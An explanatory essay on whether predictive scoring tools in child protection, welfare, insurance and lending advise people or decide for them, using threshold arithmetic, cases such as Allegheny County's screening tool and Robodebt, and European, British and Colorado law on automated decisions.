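# Predictive tools that advise and predictive tools that decide: stating the human role, and whether advisory use is fairer

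## What is the difference between a tool that advises and a tool that decides?

A predictive tool is software that uses recorded data to estimate something unknown about a case, such as the chance that a defendant will commit another crime or that a borrower will repay a loan. It can also estimate a present fact, such as whether a patient already has a disease. As Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz note in *On prediction-modelers and decision-makers* (2024), a prediction in statistics concerns anything unknown when someone acts.

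Courts, hospitals, welfare agencies, insurers and employers all use predictive tools, but in different ways. Under advisory use, a person sees the tool's output and has both the authority and the practical means to decide otherwise. Under replacement, the output settles the case without a person judging it. The same software can produce the same number from the same records under either arrangement, so the difference lies in what the organisation does with the number.

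### From an estimate to an action

Suppose a county runs a child-protection hotline. Teachers, doctors and neighbours phone in 1,000 reports, and for each one the call screeners (the staff who handle the calls) must either send an investigator or close the report. A predictive tool searches the county's records on the family and produces a risk score from 1 to 20. A higher score means a greater chance that the child will come to serious harm within two years if nobody steps in. Each score is given to 50 reports, and 100 of the 1,000 children would come to such harm without intervention.

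| Risk score | Reports | Children who would come to harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 250 | 5 | 2% |
| 6 to 10 | 250 | 10 | 4% |
| 11 to 15 | 250 | 25 | 10% |
| 16 to 20 | 250 | 60 | 24% |

(No real hotline could fill in the third column completely, since an investigation may change what happens to the child.)

This table alone does not determine which families the county investigates. For that, the county needs a threshold (a score above which it treats a case differently) and a rule for what happens on each side of it, such as "Investigate every report that scores above 15 and close the others." Scantamburlo and colleagues write that a prediction affects the world only through a policy or decision rule. They add that people judge predictions and decisions by different standards. A prediction can be checked for accuracy, but a decision has no recorded right answer to check it against,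 so it has to be judged by its purpose and its effects on people.

With the threshold at 15, the hotline investigates 250 families. Sixty of those investigations reach a child who would otherwise have come to harm. The other 190 are false positives, where the rule treats a safe child as in danger. The 750 closed reports include 40 false negatives, where the rule treats a child as safe and the child then comes to harm. The false positive rate is 21% (190 of the 900 children who were not in danger), and the false negative rate is 40% (40 of the 100 who were).

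If someone lowers the threshold to 10, the hotline investigates 500 families, misses 15 children instead of 40, and makes 415 needless visits instead of 190. The tool and its scores stay the same, and the results differ only because a person chose a different threshold.

One standard way to set the threshold for investigating is to weigh the two kinds of error against each other. Let *p* be the chance of harm, and suppose the county regards a missed child as *k* times as bad as a needless investigation. Closing the report then has an expected loss of *pk*, and investigating has an expected loss of 1 − *p*. Investigating is the better choice when *pk* is larger than 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* > 1/(1 + *k*). If *k* is 4, the county should investigate wherever the chance of harm exceeds 20%, and only the top band qualifies. If *k* is 19, the threshold falls to 5% and the band from 11 to 15 qualifies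 as well. This calculation assumes that every investigation prevents the harm and that a justified one has no downside, and neither assumption is quite true. Course notes from the University of Toronto give a general theorem by Corbett-Davies and colleagues: however the two errors are weighted, the rule with the lowest expected loss is a single threshold on the true probability. According to the notes, people dispute whether to accept this way of framing the problem.

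Scantamburlo and colleagues do a similar calculation for a bank. If the bank earns *a* on a loan that the customer repays, loses *b* on one that the customer does not, and could earn *c* by investing the money elsewhere, it should lend when the chance of repayment exceeds (*b* + *c*)/(*a* + *b*). With made-up figures of 10, 50 and 2, the cut-off is 87%. If the earnings on a repaid loan double to 20, the cut-off drops to 74%, and some applicants whom the bank would have refused get loans, although their estimated chance of repayment is the same.

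So someone has to choose *k*, or a threshold that implies it, because data about families cannot determine it. Often that person did not build the model. Scantamburlo and colleagues distinguish the prediction-modeler from the decision-maker, and observe that the two roles are commonly filled by different departments or even different companies. Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, describes decision support as a series of human choices: whether to use an algorithm for a decision, how to produce its output, and what to do with that output. He finds that organisations leave most of these choices unspecified. A hotline that buys a tool with the threshold already set has accepted a judgment about how bad it is to miss a child, possibly without anyone there having considered the question.

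### Calibration and disparity

Lippert-Rasmussen's *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* defines a score as calibrated across groups when, roughly, the same score goes with the same probability of the outcome whichever group a person belongs to. A disparity is a difference between groups in either the decisions they receive or the error rates they face, and it matters a good deal which of the two someone has measured.

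Suppose half of the 1,000 reports concern families in the north of the county and half families in the south. In both places, 24% of the children who score from 16 to 20 would come to harm, and the rates of harm also match in each lower band, so the score is calibrated. But 200 northern reports are in the top band, compared with 50 southern reports. With the threshold at 15, the hotline investigates 40% of the northern reports and 10% of the southern ones, which is a disparity in decisions.

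The error rates differ as well. In the north, investigators visit 152 of the 432 children who were never in danger, a false positive rate of 35%. In the south they visit 38 of 468, or 8%. The false negative rate is higher in the south, at 63% (20 of 32 children) compared with 29% in the north (20 of 68). Northern families get more needless visits, and southern children who are in danger are more likely to be missed. Similarly, critics of COMPAS, a risk score that some US courts use, pointed out that it produced more false positives for black offenders than for white ones. Some defenders replied that fairness required only calibration.

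### One score, four arrangements

So far the example has assumed that the rule runs untouched. The hotline has other options.

The tool could simply display the score. The screener reads the report, sees a score of 17, and does whatever seems right. The software has no threshold, and nobody can work out the hotline's errors from the table above, because those errors depend on how screeners use the score in 1,000 separate judgments. A screener might close a report that scored 19 because the records behind the score describe a household that the child left last year.

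A default is stronger. Reports scoring above 15 go to an investigator, those at 15 or below close, and a screener who wants a different result must override the tool and write down a reason. Suppose screeners override 50 of the 250 defaults to investigate. If they choose no better than chance, those 50 families include 12 children who would come to harm, so the hotline avoids 38 needless visits but misses those 12 children. If the screeners know things that the records lack, the 50 might include only 2 such children, and the hotline avoids 48 needless visits. The power to override is useful only to the extent that screeners use it on the right cases.

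The hotline could also use the score as a filter, closing every report that scores 5 or below and passing the other 750 to screeners. This would save screeners about 83 hours, at 20 minutes a report. But the tool would fully replace screeners for the 250 closed reports, including five about children who would come to harm. If a county described this arrangement as having "a human in the loop," that would be true only of the 750 reports that screeners read.

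Last, the software could open or close every case by itself. This is the only arrangement in which the hotline's errors equal the tool's, with 190 needless investigations and 40 missed children.

| Arrangement | Reports that a person judges | Errors that the threshold alone settles |
|---|---|---|
| Display only | 1,000 | None |
| Default, with reasons for overrides | 1,000 on paper | None, if screeners do examine each report |
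| Filter on low scores | 750 | 5 missed children |
| Software opens or closes every case | 0 | 190 needless investigations, 40 missed children |

Meyer explains why an organisation chooses one arrangement over another with four rules borrowed from research on dividing work between people and machines. The law may require a person. Either the person or the machine may do the task better. Cost may be the deciding factor, since an algorithm can process thousands of credit applications in an hour, while a careful person needs several minutes for each. And the people involved may want, or refuse, a human judge for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. These rules can easily conflict for the same hotline.

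### Automation by degrees

Engineers who study cockpits and control rooms met this problem long before child-protection agencies did. An early scale by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank had ten levels, from a machine that offers no help to one that acts and ignores the human. At levels in between, the machine might suggest one option, or carry it out unless the operator objects in time. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, added that the level can differ across four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

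The hotline shows why the stages help. In all four arrangements the software gathers the family's records and analyses them, and it does so almost entirely alone. The arrangements part ways at the choice of action. Even when the software makes every choice, a human investigator still knocks on the door, while closing a report takes no human hands at all. (A single number for "how automated" the filter is would be meaningless, because the answer depends on whether the report scored 5 or 6.)

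Parasuraman and colleagues also cautioned that automation changes what people do as well as taking over some of their tasks. One such change is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. For example, a screener might hear a nurse describe a suspicious injury, see a score of 3, and close the report. Researchers attribute this bias partly to people saving effort and partly to their belief that the machine analyses better than they do.

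Algorithm aversion is people's tendency to reject advice from a machine that they would accept from a person. Scantamburlo and colleagues describe it as preferring the human forecast even when the algorithm's is more accurate. It is not universal. Meyer cites experiments by Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) in which people preferred the algorithm's judgment. He also cites a review of clinical decision support in which practitioners used the system, on average, in only 34.2% of the events where they could have. That figure alone doesn't establish aversion, since a busy doctor may skip a tool that is slow or unhelpful.

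### The role on paper and the role in practice

Either tendency can give a tool a different role from the one its owner announced. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has run a real version of the hotline since August 2016, with scores from 1 to 20. The county's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* states that the tool is "designed to support, not replace, professional judgment". Another county description with the same title refers to a threshold for "mandatory screen in" at the highest scores, above which staff must investigate the allegations. The county's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) explains that the top-score flag sets a default, which staff do not have to follow. Between December 2016 and November 2018, staff followed the flag in 61 percent of flagged referrals.

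They set it aside in roughly four cases out of ten, so in practice it is much closer to advice than the word "mandatory" suggests. We can't tell from the percentage why they did so, or whether they were right. A survey of call screeners in Allegheny County (2019) hints at why. Half of them were confident that the tool could assess risk accurately, and the doubts came from a concern that it could not take a family's individual circumstances into account, such as services that were already helping the family.

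Drift in the opposite direction produces nominal human review, in which the tool is advisory on paper but the person almost never examines the case or changes the result. In the invented hotline with its default at 15, screeners may have full authority to override and a box on the form for their reasons. If the calls come too fast and every box stays empty, the hotline investigates 250 families, 190 of them needlessly, and closes the reports on 40 children who come to harm, the same counts as it would have had with no screeners.

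## What goes wrong when a tool's role is left unclear?

Suppose the county in the invented hotline example buys the scoring software and tells its screeners only that the score is there to "support" them. Nobody explains whether a score of 17 is information, a default or an order. The screeners will still use the score in some way, and the county will still have to test the software, train its staff, explain its mistakes and deal with complaints.

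The argument for stating the role is that all of this work takes a different form depending on whether the tool advises or decides. If a county never chooses the role, habit, budget and the software's default settings determine how the work is done.

| What the county has to settle | If the tool advises | If the tool decides |
|---|---|---|
| What to test | Screeners working with the score | The score and its threshold |
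| What the tool should show | Why the family scored as it did, and what the records leave out | The result, with reasons for the family |
| Staff time and training | Enough to examine every report | Enough to audit samples and hear complaints |
| Who answers for an error | The screener, and whoever set the screener's working conditions | Whoever chose the tool and the threshold |
| What a family can contest | The screener's judgment | The records, the model and the threshold |

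Each row is a separate claim, and an organisation could handle one task well by luck and another badly. A row would be false if organisations that left the role vague handled its task as well as organisations that stated the role.

### Testing the tool or testing the people who use it

A test on good past records is enough to predict the hotline's errors only if the software opens and closes every case. In the earlier example with 50 overrides, the hotline missed either 52 children or 42, depending on how much the screeners knew that was not in the records. A test of the software alone would give the same result either way.

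Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows what can happen when a tool's role changes and nobody asks whether it is good enough for the new one. The welfare agency had long compared the income people reported each fortnight with the tax office's yearly totals, and a mismatch was a reason for an officer to look into the case. Under Robodebt the government withdrew that check. The software spread the yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and treated the average as what the person had earned in each, and the person had to prove otherwise.

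Australia's Robodebt programme averaged people's annual income evenly across fortnights. Suppose a casual worker earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging gives her A$1,000 in every fortnight, so the software calculates that she underreported 13 times and owes money. This estimate would do little harm if an officer checked it against her payslips, but when used as a decision it can be wrong about anyone whose earnings vary. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, in an opinion piece on governments that delegate decisions to algorithms, report that the programme pursued 433,000 people for A$1.7 billion, and they cite a Royal Commission's verdict that it was "neither fair nor legal." Robodebt is weaker evidence about the effects of an unclear role, since the government removed the human check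 on purpose.

Allegheny County did better than the argument would predict, because it tested the score before launch and also paid for a study of what happened once screeners had it. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018) puts the score's accuracy at launch at 70 percent, measured by the area under the curve. This is the chance that the tool scores a randomly chosen child who later went into care higher than one who did not, so guessing would get 50 percent. Researchers also compared scores with hospital records and found that the rate of hospital visits for self-inflicted injury or suicide was 0.65 percent among children who scored 20 and 0.03 percent among those who scored 1.

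All of that evidence is about the score. The county had budgeted $160,000 of a total of about $1 million for the study of decisions, which came out in April 2019, 32 months after the launch. A county can therefore run the right tests while people still argue over the tool's role, but during those 32 months this county had better evidence about the software than about its own decisions.

### What the staff know, and how much time they have

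Overrides help only when a screener knows something the score leaves out, so an advisory tool should help her see what went into the score. Allegheny's tool originally showed its score on a coloured thermometer. For a household with two children who scored 12 and 16, it showed 16.

In a February 2017 survey, 94 percent of the county's call screeners said they understood what the score predicted, and 89 percent said they understood its data sources. But in interviews, Anna Kawakami and colleagues (2022) found that screeners didn't know which facts the tool used or how it weighted them, according to a summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). Some reran the tool with slightly different details to see what would change the score, which *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) calls a collaborative "game." Both findings could be true, because a screener may know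 that the score draws on jail and clinic records without knowing why a particular family got a 17. She needs to know why in order to decide whether to override the score.

The way a tool presents its result also affects families. An analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union found that the county could have built the algorithm, or shown its conclusions to screeners, in other ways that might have been less discriminatory, with no meaningful change in accuracy. The group says it asked the county and the designers for comment and got none.

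In his Harvard undergraduate thesis, *An Ethical and Technical Evaluation of the Use of Machine Learning Models* (2020), Samuel Oh attributes the problem to the tool's designers. He argues that they wanted a tool that would inform screeners but built one that makes its own judgment of each family, and that they never explained what screeners should do when that judgment conflicts with their own. The standard training lasted three hours and covered how the model worked and how well it predicted. In a survey soon after the launch, about 40 percent of screeners used the score consistently and 31 percent used it rarely or never. The survey covered fewer than 20 people, so each percentage represents only a handful of screeners. Even so, a handful is a large share of a small office, and a family's treatment could depend on who answered the phone.

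Staff need time as much as they need training. The invented hotline needs 333 hours to read all 1,000 reports at 20 minutes each, and a manager who thinks the software makes the decisions will not budget for those hours. The Allegheny hotline received 15,768 referrals in 2017, each needing 30 to 60 minutes, and had 34 screeners and supervisors. That is roughly 230 to 460 hours a year for each of them, which seems to leave time to think, though some of the staff probably worked there only occasionally.

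Social workers who take such calls in London have less time. They told Thea Snow, who wrote *Human vs Machine* for the British innovation foundation Nesta, that they were expected to get through 10 to 15 cases a day. Snow describes four things a worker in that position might do with a tool: combine it with expert judgment, as the designers intended; combine it with personal biases; ignore it; or defer to it completely. An instruction to use the tool as "support" doesn't rule out any of these.

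### Who answers for a mistake, and what a person can contest

*Moral Crumple Zones* (M. C. Elish, 2019) describes how a human operator with little control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails. The operator shields the system and the organisation behind it from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. Much of the later discussion was about their errors.

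When a tool's role is vague, a county can easily blame the screener whether she followed the tool or not. Suppose she closes a report with a low risk score of 3, and the child dies. The county can say that the tool only advises and that she should have used her own judgment. If she closes a report with a high score of 19 and the child dies, the county can say that she ignored the tool. If the county had stated the tool's role beforehand, it could use only one of these replies.

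The family has a related problem, because it can't sensibly challenge a decision without knowing who or what made it. In *Strange Loops*, Kiel Brennan-Marquez, Karen Levy and Daniel Susser (2019) separate two questions that people usually treat as one: whether a human actually controls a decision, and whether a human appears to from the outside. Some services look automatic but depend on hidden workers, while some decision letters carry a person's name even though software made the decision. The authors argue that either mismatch makes it harder for individuals to decide how to deal with a system and for the public to govern it.

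The health insurer Cigna may be an example of the second mismatch. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, published by ProPublica, Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong (2023) reported from internal documents on software that compared each treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. When the two didn't match, the software sent the claim to a company doctor to deny. Over two months in 2022, they wrote, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of the doctors' time, compared with about 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each claim.

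Cigna disputed the report, saying that the software was a simple way to speed up payment and that the review denied nobody care because it happened after treatment. Patients sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the case go forward. At that stage a court asks only whether the allegations would amount to a legal wrong if they were true, so the 1.2-second figure is still a finding by journalists that no court has confirmed. If the figure is right, a patient who writes to explain her symptoms to the doctor who rejected her claim is responding to a medical judgment that no doctor made.

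According to Defector's strongly critical article *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing*, the city's child-welfare agency holds that its algorithms need no public oversight because they only prioritise cases for staff to review and make no final decisions. That reason isn't enough by itself, because the invented hotline's filter, which closed 250 reports unread, could also be called prioritising.

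#### Avola

Publicly stating a tool's role doesn't guarantee that anyone can check it. A Dutch city lists a tool called Avola in its public register of algorithms. Caseworkers consult Avola when they decide whether someone qualifies for welfare benefits. It applies coded legal rules and doesn't predict anything, but the question of who decides is the same. The city states in the register that Avola makes no decisions automatically and that the caseworker has the final say.

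de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, gave the register entry to eight people, among them city staff, ombudsman staff and members of civil-society groups, and asked them to map how the system works. (They gave the city a fictitious name.) A legal adviser from one of the groups noted that the entry stressed the caseworker's role without showing the conditions of the work. Caseworkers might be short of time, and they might have to write a justification for quality-assurance staff whenever they departed from Avola's recommendation.

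The entry also records that the city had assessed the tool's effects on fundamental rights, but it doesn't give the results. The researchers obtained the assessment and found that, in the field on how the city measured Avola's errors, someone had written that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. Without a count of errors, a rejected applicant can't show that Avola makes a particular mistake often, and an ombudsman can't check whether caseworkers catch it. The researchers found no evidence that the city had violated anyone's rights, and their account of how a wrongful refusal might happen is hypothetical. But they did establish that the city's assurance about caseworkers is very hard for an outsider to verify.

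### How advice becomes a rule

Staff can end up following a tool without being ordered to. Suppose a report scores 17, and the default at that score is to investigate. The screener has listened to the caller and estimates the chance of harm at *p*. If a missed child is four times as bad as a needless visit, then by the calculation in the previous section, the county should want her to override the default whenever *p* is below 20%.

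But writing up an override takes her time, which she counts as equal to *c* needless visits. If she overrides and the child comes to harm, her name is on the form, and fear of blame adds *b* to the weight of 4 she already gives to a missed child. If she follows the default and the visit is needless, nobody will ask her about it. She overrides when 1 − *p* > *c* + *p*(4 + *b*), that is, when *p* < (1 − *c*)/(5 + *b*). With *c* at 0.2 and *b* at 15, she overrides only when *p* is below 4%. Every report she places between 4% and 20% goes to an investigator, against her own judgment and the county's interest.

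The figures are invented, but they show where the pressure comes from. A heavier workload or a longer form raises *c*, and a harsher inquiry after a tragedy raises *b*. Performance targets also add pressure if managers count departures from the tool against the employee.

From 2014, Poland's employment offices used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. People in the third profile could get very little. Clerks were allowed to change the result. In *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), a report for the digital-rights group Panoptykon, Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz found that clerks did so in fewer than one case in 100.

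In a later article for the research group AlgorithmWatch (2019), Niklas gave three reasons for the low rate: clerks had too little time to consider the result, feared what their supervisors would say, and believed the process was objective. The first two correspond to *c* and *b*. A low rate could also mean that the software was nearly always right. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018 because the government had set out the data it would collect in a ministerial regulation, when the constitution required a statute. The government then abandoned the scheme.

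One issue in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, is whether employees had to treat a tool's estimates as targets. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used the tool, nH Predict, to estimate how many days of care an elderly patient would need in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. In November 2023 the families of two patients who died sued in Minnesota. They allege that the company stopped paying when the estimated days ran out, over the objections of patients' own doctors, and disciplined employees who departed from the estimates. They also allege that more than 90 percent of the denials that patients appealed were reversed. UnitedHealth replied that the tool is not used to make coverage decisions and only helps staff tell families and care providers what a patient may need.

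Even if the 90 percent figure is correct, it doesn't measure the tool's error rate, because by the plaintiffs' own account only a tiny fraction of patients appeal, and those with strong cases are probably more likely to do so. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Those two could proceed largely because they depend on the role the insurer had stated in its own documents, which told customers that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The ruling did not settle whether they did.

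Pressure to follow a tool does not always change decisions. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) analyzes verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. They did not oppose the tool on principle, but when a score conflicted with their own view, they rarely changed the decision to match. They attributed the difference to the algorithm's reliance on old records and lack of context. This is good evidence that advice doesn't have to become a rule, at least in an office where colleagues discuss cases together and no one appears to be counting how often they depart from the score.

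### What "mandatory" meant in Allegheny County

When an organisation describes a tool's role in more than one way, people can end up arguing over what counts as automatic, as they did in the Allegheny dispute. In January 2018 *Wired* published an excerpt from *Automating Inequality* by the political scientist Virginia Eubanks (2018). She had written that if a family's score was high enough, the system automatically triggered an investigation. The county called this false. Eubanks replied publicly that February that a process is automatically triggered if it will go ahead unless a supervisor overrides it.

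The county's position, as it set out in its list of questions and answers that August, was that nobody had ever intended the algorithm to replace human decisions. It put "mandatory" in quotation marks because the flag was only a default, although the county documented and reviewed overrides. In the tool's first full year, staff sent these shares of reports to an investigator:

| Score category | Share investigated |
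|---|---|
| "Mandatory" | 63% |
| High | 49% |
| Medium | 43% |
| Low | 30% |
| No score | 25% |

Supervisors closed 37 percent of the reports the tool had marked for mandatory investigation, so fear of blame can't have been overwhelming. The overall share of reports investigated barely changed, from 41.7 percent in the year before the tool to 42.2 percent.

The county took the closures as proof that supervisors were free to disagree with the tool. Eubanks, citing the county's earlier figure of 30 percent, described them as top-scoring cases that staff had dismissed as baseless, and took them as evidence of an unacceptable error rate. Neither conclusion follows, because the percentage doesn't measure what happened to the children afterwards. It can't even show whether staff obeyed the flag unless the flag's purpose is settled. Allegheny County's older web page described a "mandatory screen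 in" and added that "in all other circumstances" the score did not replace clinical judgment, which implies that it did for the top scores.

Screeners had to rate each family's risk and safety before they saw the score, and they could not change the rating afterwards. Some asked for permission to change it, and the county refused. Oh reports that Eubanks also took these requests as a sign that screeners trusted the model over themselves. Oh thinks both sides were partly right, since an average across the office can hide the fact that some screeners defer to the score and others ignore it.

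Staff overrode the tool so often in its first years that it was advisory on the definitions used here. But Eubanks was right on a narrower point: a default takes effect when nobody acts, and calling it "mandatory" encouraged staff to let it. The county's own ethics review may have added to that. The reviewers wrote that there would be "significant ethical issues in not using" the most accurate measure available, and Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017) agreed. They were discussing whether to adopt the tool, but a supervisor who has read the remark may well wonder how she would defend an override. Kawakami and colleagues found screeners who felt pressure to follow the score, or who were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it.

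### Is there a case for staying vague?

Someone who manages a hotline might reply that a new tool should not have a fixed role. In 2016 nobody in Allegheny County could have known how well the score would work. By August 2018 the researchers had rebuilt the model once and were preparing a second version. They later dropped one of the two outcomes it predicted, because a high score for repeat reports could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. The rules for using the score also changed, partly because of what front-line staff told managers. If the county had specified a precise role at the start, it would probably have chosen the wrong one.

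The manager could add that the right role differs from case to case. A screener who has just spoken to a frightened teacher knows things that a screener with an anonymous tip does not. There is evidence that such discretion can do some good. *Better Together?* (2025), a randomised field experiment in child protection, found less harm to children and smaller racial disparities in screening decisions when workers had access to a tool. Their discussions also shifted towards matters that the tool's data didn't cover. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) found that workers' decisions in Allegheny were less racially disparate than the tool's alone would have been.

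All of this supports giving screeners discretion over cases. It gives much less support for leaving the tool's role vague, because "the screener decides, and the score is one thing to consider" states the role clearly and still leaves the screener free. The need to adapt is also a weak objection to stating the role, since a county can state a provisional role and revise it. Variation between cases is a more serious objection, and it raises the question of whether the county can write that variation down.

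Oh describes one way to divide decisions between software and people, which computer scientists call rejection learning. The software decides only when its confidence exceeds a set level, say 90%, and otherwise passes the case to a person. An improved version also considers where the person tends to go wrong, so the software might keep an uncertain case if the person is even less reliable on cases of that type. In both versions the software's role changes from case to case, and someone has to specify in advance when it changes.

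Allegheny County has since adopted a simpler rule of this kind, which its Department of Human Services describes in a 2024 paper. When the score is 18 to 20 and at least one child in the household is under 16, the screener sees the label "high-risk protocol" with no number, and the software sets the default to investigate. When the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least 7, the screener sees "low-risk protocol" with no number, and the default is to close the report. In all other cases, the screener sees the number and there is no default. Supervisors may override either default, and the county reports that they do so regularly.

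This answers a good part of the manager's objection. The tool's role depends on the score and the children's ages rather than on the temperament of whoever takes the call. The county can test each default separately and tell a parent which of the three situations applied. A supervisor can also see when a default applies.

The rule leaves two gaps. It doesn't specify what counts as a good reason to override a default, so supervisors still face the problem Oh identified, though only at the top and bottom of the scale. And a screener who sees a 15 still has no guidance on how much weight to give it, as in 2016. She may now have less reason to give it any, since she knows the county sets defaults for the scores it considers most informative.

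## How does the law tell advice from decision?

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 loan applications a week. Its software scores each applicant and marks 300 for refusal. A loan officer spends ten seconds on each of those files, or 50 minutes a week in total, and clicks "confirm" for all but three.

In many places the applicant's rights depend on whether the software advised the officer or made the decision. These rights can include being told about the software, getting an explanation of how it works, and arguing her case to a person. Lawmakers and judges have used three kinds of test to distinguish advice from decisions. A label test is based on what the lender or the software's maker says the tool is for, a weight test on how much the output affected the result, and a capacity test on what the officer was able to do about the output.

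### "Solely" automated decisions in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". It covers decisions that have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the decision. It must also give them meaningful information about the logic of the system.

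Nearly all of this depends on the word "solely" in Article 22. On a literal reading, the officer's click takes the lender outside the article, and the applicant loses both the prohibition and the explanation. Europe's data-protection regulators tried to prevent that in 2018 guidance, which warns organisations against "fabricating human involvement" and requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. The regulators read that requirement into Article 22, whose wording doesn't include it.

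Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) argues in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* that many risks of discrimination are similar whether a decision is fully or partly automated, in part because of automation bias. This is a reason to doubt that the law draws the line between advice and decision in the right place.

### When the score itself is the decision

A lender in Germany refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to remove entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA sent her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It added that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions. A court in Wiesbaden asked the EU's highest court whether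 Article 22 covered the scoring.

In the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the judges worked through three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the judges read it broadly. Its preamble speaks of a decision that "may include a measure" affecting a person, and they held that this was wide enough to cover the calculation of someone's chance of repaying.
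2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that software produced the score. Because the judges were looking at the score and not at the loan, it made no difference whether a bank clerk handled the application later.
3. The decision must affect the person significantly. The Wiesbaden court had found that when someone applied to a bank for a loan, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The score therefore had a "determining role", and producing it was itself a decision.

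The judges also reasoned that if the score were only a preparatory step, as SCHUFA argued, and the bank's refusal were the decision, OQ could get an explanation from neither. SCHUFA wouldn't have to give her one, because it had made no decision, and the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Under the ruling, scoring of this kind is unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies. The judges left it to the Wiesbaden court to examine whether German law supplied one.

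This test depends on how much weight the score is given, which is a matter of evidence. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks used it. The same score could presumably be a decision at a bank that turns away nearly every low scorer and advice at a bank that often lends to them, though SCHUFA controls neither bank.

It is less clear what the ruling means for the invented lender, which runs its own software. The officer followed the software in 297 of 300 cases, so its output carries at least as much weight as SCHUFA's did. But the argument about a gap in protection is weaker here, because one company both holds the method and makes the final decision.

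### Two reforms of Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the new text would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. National governments seem to have at least partly agreed. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April note on a compromise text, describes a version that keeps the prohibition and changes the preamble. Under the new preamble, an automated decision could count as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it.

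At present, the lender can't be sure that full automation is "necessary" when an officer could read the files, so the cautious choice is to add an officer who clicks to confirm each decision. If the compromise became law, the lender would have less reason to pretend that a person decides. It could automate openly, but would owe the applicant a human hearing afterwards.

Article 22 has not changed as of late 2026. EU governments agreed on their negotiating position in October, and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that talks with the European Parliament would start only after its members had agreed on their own.

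In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has already replaced Article 22 with new provisions, which took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone. British lenders may automate most decisions if they tell the applicant, let her respond, and offer her a human who can reconsider. The strict limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

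Britain made it harder to pass off a predictive tool as advisory and gave its users less reason to try. A ten-second click probably isn't meaningful human involvement, but a lender can still use the software if it admits that its staff aren't meaningfully involved.

### Any real influence

Of the laws compared here, Colorado's has the broadest test of how much weight a tool's output must carry in a decision. In May 2026 the state replaced a 2024 AI law that had never taken effect. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers software whose output "materially influences" an important decision about someone's job, loan, home, insurance, education, health care or public benefits. The output must be a "non-de minimis factor" (more than a trivial one) and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. The law firm Goodwin, in *Colorado Enacts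 Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), thinks this is probably a lower bar than the "substantial factor" in the earlier law.

The law therefore covers advisory use from the start. A lender gains little by having an officer review each file, whether she spends ten seconds or 20 minutes on it. The lender must still notify applicants that it uses the software and, within 30 days of a refusal, describe the part the software played.

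Influence is harder to prove. Suppose the officer, working alone, would have refused 290 of the 300 applicants whom the software marked. With the software she refused 297. Her decisions matched the output 99% of the time, but the output changed only seven of them, or about 2%. The lender's records would show the 99% match but not the 290 refusals she would have made alone, because she never judged those files without the score.

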